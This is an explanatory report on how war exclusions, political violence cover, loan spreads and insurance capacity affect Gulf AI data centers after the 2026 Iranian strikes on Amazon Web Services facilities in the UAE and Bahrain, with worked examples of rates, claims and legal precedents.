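# War risk and insurance for Gulf AI data centers after the 2026 strikes on Amazon

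## The strikes, the warning and how war damage is insured

On 27 March 2026 Steve Witkoff, the United States' special envoy for the Middle East, told investors in Miami Beach that the war with Iran had made data centers in the Gulf hard to finance. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar had spent several years courting investment in very large data centers, full of specialised chips, where companies train and run AI models. Their state investment funds have also put money into these data centers. On 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones damaged three data centers in the UAE and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Anyone with money in a Gulf data center then had to ask whether an insurer, a bank, the developer or a government would pay if a drone hit it.

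The best-known version of Witkoff's warning comes from a column in the news outlet Semafor by Winston Ma, an adjunct professor at NYU School of Law who writes on state investment funds. In Ma's account, Witkoff warned of a "risk premium" on the Gulf because data centers and other infrastructure there might be "blown up". Neither phrase appears in the host's own summary of the event, FII Institute's *Capital in Motion* (2026). It quotes Witkoff as saying "Banks are not underwriting" and asking how anyone could "successfully put up a $500 billion hyperscale data center", meaning one of the size that the largest cloud companies build. In the summary's paraphrase, lenders have to judge whether a wider regional war could endanger the asset. The $500 billion figure is probably not meant literally, since it is about 70% of the $715 billion that the International Energy Agency expects to be invested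 in data centers worldwide in 2026, according to Global Trade Review's *Risk, reframed* (2026).

Witkoff was speaking at the Future Investment Initiative's Priority summit, an annual American meeting backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The summit draws investors, chief executives and venture capitalists, and Witkoff spoke with its host, Richard Attias, before President Trump's address, according to Miami Herald's *In Miami Beach, Trump defends Iran War dragging into a fifth week* (2026). Attias told Semafor that about 1,900 delegates had registered, nearly 60% of them from the United States; the institute later counted 1,707 attendees. The attendees were largely the people whose capital the Gulf governments hoped to attract.

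Witkoff had a reason to dwell on the cost of war, since he was also negotiating its end. He told the same audience that talks with Iran were real and that he hoped for meetings "this week", and he called the passage of ships through the Strait of Hormuz a very good sign, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Trump urges Saudi Arabia to join Abraham Accords*. About a fifth of the world's oil consumption normally passes through that strait. In the host's summary, too, investment now depends on political stability. So the remark was partly an argument for a peace deal, and Witkoff gave no figures for loans refused or repriced. But he founded a property company, the Witkoff Group, and presumably knows how banks assess buildings. Justin Alexander, an economist who covers the Gulf, told Fitzgerald, "You can launch a cheap drone and knock out expensive data centres." Alexander still expected the region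 to keep a large role in AI, because it has capital, cheap energy and access to advanced chips.

### The war in 2026

- 28 February: The United States and Israel attacked Iran; Akan (2026), in *Trump Urges Saudi–Israel Normalization After Iran War Ends*, dates the war from that day.
- 1 March: Iranian drones damaged the three Amazon data centers.
- 31 March: Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps named 18 US technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, as legitimate military targets, according to Lockton's *Physical damage and business interruption*.
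- June: Iran and the United States agreed an interim deal.
- July: Fighting resumed, with strikes on Bahrain.
- 12 August: A senior Iranian source reported no progress in reviving the June deal, a day after attacks on shipping, according to Hafezi and Elwelly (2026), in *Iran says no progress on reviving interim peace deal with US*.
- September: A further round of exchanges followed.
- 2 November: Iran said that contacts with Washington continued, while China and Russia warned against renewed military action, as The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026) reported.
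- 24 November: Iran set seven conditions for any talks, according to Hilotin, Borbon and colleagues (2026), in *Middle East conflict*.
- 2 December: Trump ruled out a deal with Iran, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence pact, as Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues (2026), in *Middle East conflict*, reported.
- 5 December: Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the state of "no war and no peace" could not last; a US naval blockade was in force, and an American F-16 had gone down near Hormuz the day before, according to Stephen N R (2026), in *‘All negotiations with the US have ended up with war’*.
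- 6 December: The Houthis, the Yemeni movement allied with Iran, targeted Riyadh while US-Iranian talks stood deadlocked, as Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues (2026), in *Middle East War*, reported.

The list of 31 March made the nationality of a building's owner or tenant part of the danger. A stray missile might hit a hotel in Dubai, but Iran had now said it would target data centers with an American company's name on them. Chris McGuire, a former technology official on the US National Security Council, had already said that building more in the region might mean "missile defense on data centers", a remark Fortune (2026) repeated.

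The other is that no settlement held for long. In March Cliff Kupchan, chairman of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, had said the end of the war was unlikely to bring a stable peace. In an op-ed that Fortune (2026) described, he argued that Iran would keep drones, mines and fast boats even if it bargained away its longer-range ballistic missiles. He was writing about tankers in the strait, but the damage to Amazon's buildings also came from drones.

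### What each kind of insurance pays for

A data center owner's basic cover is a property policy, which pays to repair or replace the building and its equipment after a fire, a flood or similar damage. The law firm Reed Smith describes commercial property and business interruption policies as the first line of defence for companies with losses from the strikes, but says war exclusions may limit or remove that cover.

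The war exclusion is a clause in an ordinary policy that removes cover for damage from war or warlike action. The standard forms that Hart Energy (2026) quotes bar cover for any loss "caused by or resulting from" a state's hostile or warlike acts. The words "resulting from" matter for a data center because drones start fires, and the water that puts out a fire can ruin servers that the flames missed. A property policy would normally cover fire and water damage, but if a state's drone started the fire, the insurer can trace the whole loss back to the drone.

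Owners have some room to dispute an exclusion. Hart Energy sees a credible case for the policyholder when the damaged building is in a Gulf country that is not a party to the war, such as Qatar or Saudi Arabia. Osborne Clarke's *Middle East conflict raises coverage considerations for insurance policyholders* (2026) notes that exclusion clauses vary significantly and that some depend on whether anyone can attribute the attack to a state, which might help the owner of a building hit by a drone of uncertain origin. These arguments are useful to an owner who has already suffered a loss, but much less useful to a bank deciding whether to lend, because the bank would be relying on a lawsuit that the borrower might not win.

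Contractors' all-risks insurance covers damage to a site during construction, and delay-in-start-up insurance covers the cost of opening late. Both also usually exclude war and terrorism unless the developer has arranged an extension, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Conflict and geopolitical instability* (2026). This matters for the Gulf's AI plans because much of the promised computing power still has to be built.

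To fill the gap, an owner buys political violence insurance, either as a separate policy or as an extra section of an existing one. The products in this market are similar but differ in whether they cover a drone strike. Lockton, an insurance broker, describes the main differences. Sabotage and terrorism insurance generally requires a political, ideological or religious motive, so it may not cover an attack by a state's armed forces. War risk insurance tends to cover declared or traditional forms of conflict. Full political violence insurance covers risks ranging from riots to terrorism, insurrection and warlike events, but insurers sell it in tiers, and a buyer who chose the lower tiers may not be covered for war on land. American owners cannot rely on the US government's terrorism insurance programme either, because it does not protect property abroad.

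Lockton makes money by arranging such cover and recommends the widest version. But S&P Global made the same basic point, identifying political violence and war-on-land policies as the ones that property damage from the attacks would trigger, for both insurers and their reinsurers.

Besides paying for repairs, an owner loses income while operations are stopped. Business interruption cover replaces that income, but usually only if insured physical damage caused the stop, and a data center can stop operating without being damaged itself. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* predicts that many outage losses will begin at "dependent property", such as a power plant, a pipeline or a transmission network. An owner can buy contingent business interruption cover for damage at a supplier's or customer's site, and a non-damage extension for events such as a loss of utilities or a closed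 road. Even then, disputes tend to be about how broadly the policy defines dependent property and how direct the supplier's link to the owner must be. Seventeen submarine cables run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, according to Fortune. Whether a cut cable would trigger a particular policy depends on its wording.

Political risk insurance instead protects lenders and shareholders. It covers their losses if a government seizes their investment, stops them from moving money out of the country, or breaks a contract with them. Many policies also cover political violence. A court has already ruled on the difference between political risk and political violence cover. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, they seized a company's warehouse, and the company's claim led to one under a political violence reinsurance policy. According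 to Simmons & Simmons's account of the judgment, the court held that the policy's cover for physical damage did not extend to loss by seizure, which the policy excluded, so nothing was owed for the warehouse, which was still standing.

Political risk insurance also affects the price of loans. Marsh's *Middle East conflict*, a broker's guide for data center investors, presents it as a way to make up shortfalls in an investor's return and get better financing terms. Marsh sells this insurance, but the effect on loans is plausible, because a bank that can claim on an insurer when the borrower's country goes to war has less to lose and can lend more cheaply.

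### Limit, rate and capacity

Three numbers determine how much protection an owner has. The limit is the most a policy will pay. The rate is the yearly premium divided by the limit. Capacity is the total limit that insurers together are willing to sell on one property or in one area.

Suppose a data center is worth $1 billion, and its owner buys war cover with a limit of $100 million for $250,000 a year. The rate is

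$$\frac{\$250{,}000}{\$100{,}000{,}000} = 0.25\%.$$

If a drone does $130 million of damage, the insurer pays $100 million and the owner pays the other $30 million, ignoring any deductible (the first part of a loss, which the owner pays). Insuring the full $1 billion at the same rate would cost $2.5 million a year. But if insurers together will sell only $600 million of cover on that site, the other $400 million can't be insured at any price. The $250,000 premium is what a $100 million policy in the region actually cost before the war; by early April the same policy cost 20 times as much, according to Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*.

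Capacity matters because many lenders want a data center insured for its full value. The insurer Zurich called this a "significant stress point" for the market, in a report that Global Trade Review cites. Two other insurers, Coface and Allianz, told the magazine that they had no current concerns about capacity. But they were discussing the worldwide building boom, so we can infer little from their answer about how much war cover anyone would sell on a single site in Abu Dhabi.

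Insurers limit capacity because of accumulation, the sum of an insurer's policies that one event or one war could hit at once. An insurer covering ten buildings in distant cities can expect most of them to survive any given fire, but it has no such assurance if all ten are within reach of the same drones. Todd Lynady of the broker WTW complained to Global Trade Review that the market pays too little attention to this "stacking and clashing of risk", even when underwriters spread their money over different borrowers and projects.

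Insurers pass on part of the accumulation by buying reinsurance, which is insurance on their own losses. The reinsurer's decisions affect the data center's owner, even though the two have no dealings, because an insurer that cannot pass on war risk has to sell less war cover or charge more for it. How much the reinsurer owes can depend on whether several strikes count as one event. For example, a reinsurance contract might pay whatever an insurer loses above $50 million in any one event, and drones might do $40 million of insured damage at each of three sites on the same night. The reinsurer owes $70 million of the $120 million loss if the strikes count as one event, but nothing if they count as three, because no single loss reaches $50 million. According to Simmons & Simmons, deciding such a case means settling whether some common factor links the losses, whether it caused each of them in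 a strong enough sense, and whether it is too remote. The result may also depend on whether the contract aggregates losses by "event" or by "originating cause".

### Three meanings of "risk premium"

A "risk premium" on Gulf data centers can mean three different things. Suppose the $1 billion data center above has $700 million of bank loans and $300 million of shareholders' money.

The first meaning is a more expensive insurance policy. The owner pays the insurer a premium, and in return the insurer covers damage up to the policy's limit. In finance, the term properly refers to the extra return that an investor or lender demands for bearing a risk, but people often confuse the two in conversation.

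The second is a wider loan spread. The spread is the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate. If the banks raise it from 2 to 3 percentage points, the project owes them an extra $7 million a year as compensation for keeping the risk. Banks have particular reason to worry about project finance, where repayment depends on one project's income and the project's assets are the only security. If the project is a single data center, damage to it may leave the borrower with no income, whereas a company with fifty data centers can keep paying its debts after losing one.

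Third, shareholders may demand a higher return. If they want 15% a year on their $300 million instead of 12%, the project has to promise another $9 million of annual profit. Nobody is billed for this, but projects that cannot promise the higher return do not get built. The required return also varies by shareholder. Yasir al-Rumayyan, who heads Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, told the Miami summit that the fund measures its returns in decades, and Ma's column argues that this lets Gulf state funds hold on through shocks that would frighten private equity firms. A state fund that still accepts 12% during a war is in effect carrying the risk itself.

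These costs partly replace one another, so adding them up can count the same risk twice. A bank whose loan is well insured does not need to charge the borrower again for war damage. Where insurance capacity runs out, the banks or shareholders bear the uninsured risk and charge for it through the loan spread or the required return. War policies commonly run for a year, and their price can fall quickly once the fighting stops, but lenders are exposed for the whole term of a long loan. If Kupchan is right about the peace, lenders could stay wary well after insurance has become cheaper.

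Witkoff's words fit the second meaning best. Insurers underwrite when they accept a risk, but a bank also underwrites a loan when it commits to provide the money, and Witkoff was talking about banks and how to finance a building. Taken literally, he was describing something harsher than a wider spread, because banks that "are not underwriting" have stopped offering the loan. That is reasonable when the danger is physical destruction, since an extra point of interest is worth very little if the building that was going to earn it has burned down. The phrase "risk premium", if Ma reported it exactly, fits the spread or the shareholders' return equally well, but not the price of an insurance policy.

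The remark was too strong as a description of the whole market. Semafor reported from the same summit that Western bankers had become less willing to travel to the Gulf but that deals had not stopped. A week after the Amazon strikes, the fund manager Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion AI infrastructure partnership with Qatar's state fund, according to Ma, although a statement by two investors is weak evidence about banks. Fortune (2026) reported that the rating agency Fitch kept its ratings and stable outlooks on five of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states at the end of May. This is also limited evidence, because those ratings measure whether a government will repay its debts, while a project-finance lender depends on one building. The closest evidence on lenders comes from November, when *Project financiers hold the line* (Gavin, 2026) described Gulf lenders as reassessing risk amid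 tighter credit limits, while the region's need for infrastructure had not diminished. Tighter limits would first hurt the largest projects, such as the giant data center Witkoff used as his example.

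## Amazon's damaged data centers in Bahrain and the UAE

Amazon Web Services (AWS) at first described the attack of 1 March as a local power problem. That afternoon it reported that one availability zone in its UAE region, mec1-az2, had lost power, according to a copy of its status log in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). A region is a cluster of data centers that AWS sells as one location. An availability zone is a group of one or more of those data centers, meant to fail independently of the others so that customers can switch to another zone. AWS told customers to use the region's other zones. Soon afterwards it told them to restore their systems from remote backups in a different region, "ideally in Europe", as 404 Media reported.

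Late on 2 March, AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its buildings in the UAE and that a third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power supply, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery because the damage was physical.

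One Bahrain zone had been out since 1 March, and a second began failing around 23 March, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a status page from Alkira, a networking company that runs on AWS. Amazon's statement in The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, apparently about the same failure, did not say whether a drone had hit the building or something near it. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* described another strike, one day after Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) threatened American technology companies. On 30 April AWS said that restoring normal operations in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*.

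Iran attacked the Bahrain sites again in July, this time with missiles. The IRGC said it had "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's data center there in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). The conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes on a site in the town of Askar on 18 and 21 July and on another in Zallaq on 24 July, ICT Business reported. Bloomberg compared satellite pictures released by the IRGC with lower-resolution images from the European Space Agency and found damage at both sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Adam Farrar, the Bloomberg analyst who examined the European images, said they did not show how extensive the damage was. Amazon declined to comment. The hits are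 therefore well supported, but the IRGC's claim that it destroyed the infrastructure is unconfirmed.

The telecom company Batelco runs the Askar site, which hosts AWS equipment. A single missile strike there could lead to claims under two companies' policies, one covering the building and one covering the servers inside.

On 15 September AWS told customers that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in" the UAE zone mec1-az2, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that AWS also could not restore anything held only in the Bahrain region. Customers with a copy elsewhere could rebuild from it, and AWS said that most had done so. AWS was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones and was replacing the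 damaged infrastructure. It promised an update "in the coming months".

Between April and September, AWS went from planning a slow repair to giving up on one zone and one whole region. The July missiles were probably part of the reason in Bahrain. They can't explain the decision to give up on mec1-az2, which is in the UAE, so the March damage there was presumably worse than AWS first thought.

### Why several zones failed together

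Many cloud services keep copies of a customer's data in three zones and need a majority of the copies to agree before they accept a change. They can lose one zone and carry on, but not two. Suppose each zone has a 1% chance of being out of service on any given day. If the zones really do fail independently, the chance that at least two are out on the same day is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

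or about one day in nine years. Separate power supplies and separate buildings make that assumption reasonable for fires and broken transformers.

The assumption fails in a war. A region's zones are close enough together to copy data to one another with little delay, so they are also within range of the same drones. They all belong to the American company that Iran chose to attack. If a night's attack gives each of three zones a 50% chance of serious damage, the chance of losing at least two is also 50%. Insurers call this problem accumulation.

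*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the 1 March attack badly impaired two of the three AWS zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of the standard backup model to simultaneous physical damage at several sites. AWS later agreed, at least about Bahrain, writing in its September notice that the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (quoted in *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored*, Dalatey, 2026).

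Keeping a copy in a distant region worked. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and food delivery company, moved to other data centers overnight. A UAE customer that had chosen Bahrain as its second region had much less protection, because Iran hit both countries on the same day.

Some customers could not legally keep a copy of their data abroad. Gulf governments require certain public-sector data to stay inside their borders, and Abuwasel notes that contractors bidding for government work must follow the same rule. A company that complied may have kept its backups in the region under attack, and moving the data abroad in an emergency could break the law. These rules help explain why cloud companies build in the Gulf, and they prevent Amazon from serving all of these customers from Frankfurt.

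### The $150 million and Amazon's accounts

The figure most often cited for the strikes is $150 million. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* takes it from Forbes, which reported it as the cost of credits to customers. Ars Technica described it more precisely as an estimate of the usage charges that AWS waived for March. It is therefore an estimate of one month's lost income and excludes repair and replacement costs.

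It is also unclear which countries the estimate covers. In an email to customers, reposted by longform.social, AWS waived "all usage-related charges in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region for March 2026", and that code refers only to the UAE region.

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter neither confirms nor contradicts the $150 million figure. A waiver would normally reduce sales instead of appearing as an expense. AWS had sales of $37.6 billion in the quarter, up 28% on the year before. Amazon attributed the growth mainly to increased customer usage, partly offset by pricing changes. It did not mention a waiver, but $150 million would be only 0.4% of the quarter's sales, too small to need explaining. The figure is plausible for a minor region because it is a little over 1% of what AWS sells worldwide in a month.

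The waiver probably lasted well past March, because AWS said on 30 April that it had suspended billing in the affected regions. At $150 million a month, seven months would total just over $1 billion by the end of September. The real loss is likely to be considerably smaller, because customers who moved to another AWS region started paying for capacity there.

Amazon recorded the physical damage elsewhere in its accounts, under "other operating expense", which was $447 million for the first quarter, against $308 million a year earlier. It attributed the expense mainly to charges for the damaged Middle East data centers, write-downs of other assets and the amortization of intangible assets (the gradual writing-off of things like acquired patents). Amazon did not report the damage separately, and it can't be calculated from the $139 million increase because the other items could also have risen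 or fallen. The first-quarter damage charge in this line was probably below $447 million, and that figure predates the July missiles and the September notice.

Amazon could easily absorb a loss of that size. AWS added $41.5 billion of property and equipment in the same three months, or about $460 million a day, and the whole company held $143 billion in cash and securities.

Moneywise states flatly that insurance paid for none of the damage, based only on a remark to Forbes by Tom Harper, a data center specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher: "Typically, a policy excludes war." That is right about ordinary property policies, but Harper was describing policies in general. Amazon could have bought war cover separately, or it could have decided that it had enough cash to be better off carrying the risk itself.

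Amazon does not appear to have disclosed which it did. It warned in the quarterly filing that "our insurance may not provide sufficient coverage to compensate for related losses", but the warning covers many risks, including earthquakes and hackers. It also listed "self-insurance liabilities" among its accounting estimates, which means it bears some of its own risks, but it did not link these liabilities to data centers. The claim that Amazon's insurers paid nothing may well be true, but it is unproven.

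Amazon has little hope of recovering its losses from Iran. Abuwasel points to a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables the US Navy cut during the Spanish-American War. The British company that owned the cables sought compensation and lost, because the tribunal treated the cutting as a legitimate act of war. The company's contracts had also required it to carry Spanish government messages. Iran justified the March attack by saying that AWS supported the American military, a claim that, if accepted, would put Amazon in the cable company's position.

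### A bank's claim, step by step

Amazon's customers also had losses. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and two payments companies reported outages. A hypothetical Dubai bank that pays AWS $200,000 a month could lose $3 million in fees if the attack took its app offline for three days, and spend another $1 million rebuilding its systems in Europe.

The bank would look first at its cloud contract. AWS's standard uptime guarantees offer credits against the customer's bill, not compensation for lost business. The force majeure clause in its standard agreement also excuses failures caused by events beyond a party's control, and it names war as one of them. A large bank may have negotiated better terms, but few cloud providers would agree to insure a customer's profits.

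Abuwasel, a lawyer who litigates in the UAE, thinks local courts would be less forgiving of a provider than such a clause suggests. In 2017 three levels of the Dubai courts ruled on a charter flight that an operator had cancelled when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. They held that the operator had promised a result, not just its best efforts, and rejected its force majeure defence because the parties had signed during a war and could expect disruption. The contract was dissolved and the operator bore the loss.

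This precedent would probably help the imaginary bank less than Abuwasel implies. If the bank signed with AWS in 2023, AWS can answer that the UAE was not under drone attack at the time. A customer who signed in April 2026 would have a much better argument. Cloud contracts also often choose a foreign law and foreign courts, which could keep the dispute out of Dubai. The remedy in Abuwasel's account is a refund, but AWS had already waived the March bill, so the bank has its $200,000 and is still out of pocket by $4 million.

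Next the bank turns to its own insurance, where it needs contingent business interruption cover because the drone hit Amazon's property, not its own. The insurer may ask whether a cloud company counts as a supplier and whether three days exceeds the waiting period before cover begins. The bank also has to prove what it was running and what it lost. According to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, AWS made that harder by removing the March usage records from its billing tool when it waived the charges.

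Even if the bank gets past all of that, contingent cover generally pays only if the supplier's damage came from a cause that the policy would insure at the bank's own premises. If the policy excludes war, it excludes a drone strike on Amazon just as it would one on the bank's head office. Cyber insurance often covers cloud outages but commonly excludes both war and physical damage. Unless the bank had bought political violence cover that extends to its suppliers, it bears the $4 million itself.

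Abuwasel writes that many affected companies had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and did not know that their work ran through the region. These companies would have had no reason to buy war cover there.

### What an insurer must prove

In American and English courts, the policyholder generally has to prove that it suffered a loss of the kind the policy covers, and the insurer then has to prove that an exclusion applies. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. To rely on a typical war exclusion, the insurer has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the act was hostile or warlike, that a government, its forces or its agents carried it out, and that it caused the damage.

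*Merck v. Ace* shows that an insurer can lose a dispute over a war exclusion even when a government was probably responsible for the damage. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting package to companies around the world. It disabled about 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck, which put its losses at roughly $1.4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. Merck's property insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents.

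In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck. The insurers had argued that "hostile" covers any act that reflects ill will by a government. The court held that the exclusion required military action to be involved, and that an attack on accounting software used by ordinary businesses did not qualify, whoever had launched it. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. The ruling therefore comes from an intermediate state court and would not bind a judge in London or Dubai.

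*Merck* poses little obstacle to an insurer facing a claim over the March strikes. The judges in that case had to decide whether computer code could be warlike at all, whereas a state's forces firing an armed drone at a building during a war is a very clear example of military action. Merck was also a bystander, hit by a program that had spread far beyond Ukraine, but the IRGC said it chose Amazon deliberately.

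Attribution is also easier than it was for NotPetya, for which Russia denied responsibility. The IRGC, which is part of Iran's armed forces, claimed the March strikes, and AWS publicly blamed drones and the "ongoing conflict in the Middle East". An insurer could use AWS's statement against Amazon. The statement would also help to establish causation for the near miss in Bahrain, since AWS said the nearby strike had damaged its infrastructure.

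A claim of responsibility is not conclusive, because armies at war exaggerate. Iran also said it had targeted Microsoft's facilities, and Microsoft denied any hits or outages. An insurer would want independent evidence, such as drone fragments, radar records or the July satellite images. Still, corroborating an admission is far easier than tracing anonymous code to a government that denies writing it.

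Owners are more likely to win a claim when the attacker is not clearly a state. In 1974 a US appeals court made Pan Am's ordinary insurers pay for an airliner that Palestinian militants had hijacked and blown up, because the militants were not a government. In 2019 another US appeals court ruled that two exclusions in a television producer's policy, one for war and one for warlike action by a military force, did not apply to Hamas rockets fired from Gaza. It sent a third exclusion, for insurrection, rebellion or revolution, back to the lower court. A Houthi drone that hit a data center in Riyadh would raise the same issue. The insurer would have to show that the Houthis count as a de facto government, which is arguable because they have controlled Yemen's capital since 2014, or that they were acting as Iran's agents. Some insurers avoid this problem by excluding warlike acts by any organised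 armed group, so the owner's claim could depend on the exact wording of the exclusion.

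## A $100 million war policy before and after the strikes

An owner can avoid a court dispute over who sent a drone by buying war cover in advance. The most quoted price comes from Joe Peiser, who runs the risk capital business of the insurance broker Aon. On 2 April 2026 he told Hoffman that a $100 million policy against war and terrorism damage in the Middle East cost $5 million a year, up from $250,000 before the fighting. He said data center developers had previously been able to buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single property, but "today the max we could probably do is $100 million."

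The rate therefore rose twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%, while capacity for one data center fell to a thirtieth of its former level.

These are round numbers from an interview. Peiser did not specify the country, the type of building or the deductible, and "we" presumably means Aon, so another broker might have found more cover. The $5 million was the price for someone buying in April, and most insured owners were not yet paying the new price. Peiser estimated that insurers had $50 billion of war policies in force in the region at the old, lower premiums.

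### How well other sources support the figures

For a short time after the strikes, new buyers could hardly get a quote. Underwriters had paused new political violence business in key Gulf states by 4 March, according to Laura Burns of the broker WTW (Abbott, 2026, *PRI market pauses accepting new Gulf political violence risks*). By 27 March, six days before Peiser spoke, her colleague Fergus Critchley described a market that was working again, with insurers selling smaller amounts on tighter terms and at higher rates (Wells, 2026, *Continued Middle East conflict drives ‘new equilibrium’*).

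Other estimates support Peiser's price. Asia Insurance Post's *India, Middle East, and Africa see declining P&C rates in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that Marsh, a rival broker, gave a range of 2% to 11% for political violence cover in its first-quarter index. S&P Global Ratings put war cover for Gulf real estate at about 6% to 8% of the property's value, up from well below 1% in peacetime, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026). The S&P figure is not strictly comparable, because a percentage of the property's value equals the rate only when the policy covers the whole property. If 0.25% was typical before the war, Marsh's range implies that rates rose to between 8 and 44 times their prewar level, and Peiser's twentyfold increase is near the middle of that range.

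The capacity figures agree less well. Marsh reported a fall from more than $1 billion to about $200 million, a factor of about five instead of thirty. The two brokers' estimates of capacity after the strikes differ by only $100 million, which is close for estimates made about three weeks apart in a fast-moving market. They differ mostly on the starting point. WTW put pre-war capacity at about $3.5 billion for war and $5 billion for terrorism. Recamara (2026), in *Middle East conflict puts terrorism insurance accumulation risk in the spotlight*, reported that Marsh itself had said in March that insurers could typically offer $1 billion to $4 billion of terrorism cover on one property, depending on its location and on what else they insured nearby. Peiser's $3 billion was probably the most a developer could get for a very good site, and Marsh's $1 billion may be closer to what an ordinary Gulf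 buyer could expect.

Low prices before the strikes explain very little of the rise from 0.25% to 5%. Lockton's *Political Violence Market Update 2026* (2026) describes about £350 million of new capacity, much of it from Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for specialist insurers. Competition had cut political violence rates by an average of 8%, but reversing that cut would raise a 0.25% rate only to about 0.27%.

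The April policy may also have offered less protection. Critchley's "tighter terms" would suggest so, but they are hard to reconcile with Lockton's *Political Violence & War Coverage*, an undated guide for clients with interests in the Gulf, which says that wordings stayed broadly the same and buyers noticed the change mainly in price and availability. Suresh Nair of the Dubai broker Gargash also mentioned high deductibles, which along with the cost led many clients to put off buying, according to Middle East Insurance Review's *UAE* (2026). If an owner's deductible rises from $1 million to $10 million, a $9 million fire that was mostly insured is no longer insured at all. For such an owner, the price of the same protection rose more than twentyfold.

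Insurers had reacted similarly in Israel in late 2023. An underwriter at Mosaic, a specialist insurer, told S&P Global that the limits on offer were "a fraction" of those in expiring policies. Another insurer, Inigo, was still offering quotes, but at very high rates for places within range of rockets from Gaza.

### What a 5% rate implies about the danger

Leaving costs aside, an insurer breaks even when the premium equals the average yearly claim. If every claim is for the full limit, the break-even yearly chance of a claim equals the rate. A premium of $250,000 on a $100 million policy pays for one full-limit loss every 400 years, and a premium of $5 million pays for one every 20 years. Premiums at the two ends of Marsh's range pay for one every 50 years and one every nine years.

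If commissions, salaries and the insurer's other costs take 40% of the $5 million premium, $3 million is left for claims. That pays for a $100 million claim every 33 years, so the break-even chance drops from 5% to 3%.

Partial damage pushes the number back up. A drone that burns out one hall of a building may cause a claim well below the limit. If the average claim is $40 million, the insurer's $3 million pays for one every 13 years, and the break-even chance of a damaging strike is 7.5%. In general,

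$$p = \frac{r(1-e)}{s},$$

where *p* is the yearly chance of a claim, *r* the rate, *e* the share of the premium that goes on expenses, and *s* the average claim as a share of the limit. With expenses at 40%, the two corrections cancel out if the average claim is 60% of the limit.

The value of the property heavily affects *s*. A $100 million policy on a $100 million building pays in full only if the building is a total loss. On a $4 billion campus, the same policy is used up once damage reaches 2.5% of the property's value, so almost any serious strike would be a full-limit loss. An insurer charging both owners 5% would be giving the campus a better deal. Some political violence policies in the Middle East had full-limit losses in 2026, according to Marsh's second-quarter index, as reported in Middle East Insurance Review's *MEA & India* (2026).

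The insurers probably put the chance of a loss below the 5% break-even figure, though it's hard to say by how much. They also charge for accumulation, and in 2026 they could charge more because so many owners wanted cover. Some reinsurers were receiving more than 50 requests a day around the middle of the year, according to Howden Re's *Navigating a market in motion*, a reinsurance broker's review of the 1 July renewals.

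### Three data centers out of 233

About six weeks into the war, Ma wrote that only three of the 233 data centers operating in the Gulf had been affected. That is 1.3%, roughly a quarter of the simplest break-even figure. An owner who took 1.3% as the yearly chance of losing $100 million would expect to recover an average of $1.3 million a year for a premium of $5 million, and might reasonably decide not to buy the policy.

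Ma argued that the Gulf's computing system as a whole had absorbed the attack. The count is some evidence for that, but it is a poor forecast of what will happen to a particular building over the next year.

One problem is that the count covers only six weeks. At the same pace, Iran would have hit 26 data centers in a year, or 11%, but that extrapolation is hardly better than the original count because all three hits came from a single day's attack. Statistically, they are closer to one observation than to three, and one observation is not enough to estimate a yearly frequency.

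The average of 1.3% also treats every data center as an equally likely target, although all three that were hit belonged to Amazon. If, hypothetically, 20 of the 233 belonged to companies that Iran had threatened by name, the share hit would be 15% for those 20 and zero for the other 213. Reinsurers evidently also considered some sites riskier than others. Howden Re found that many of them were declining Middle Eastern risks that involved "Western interests", while cover was easier to place for a single site with a small limit.

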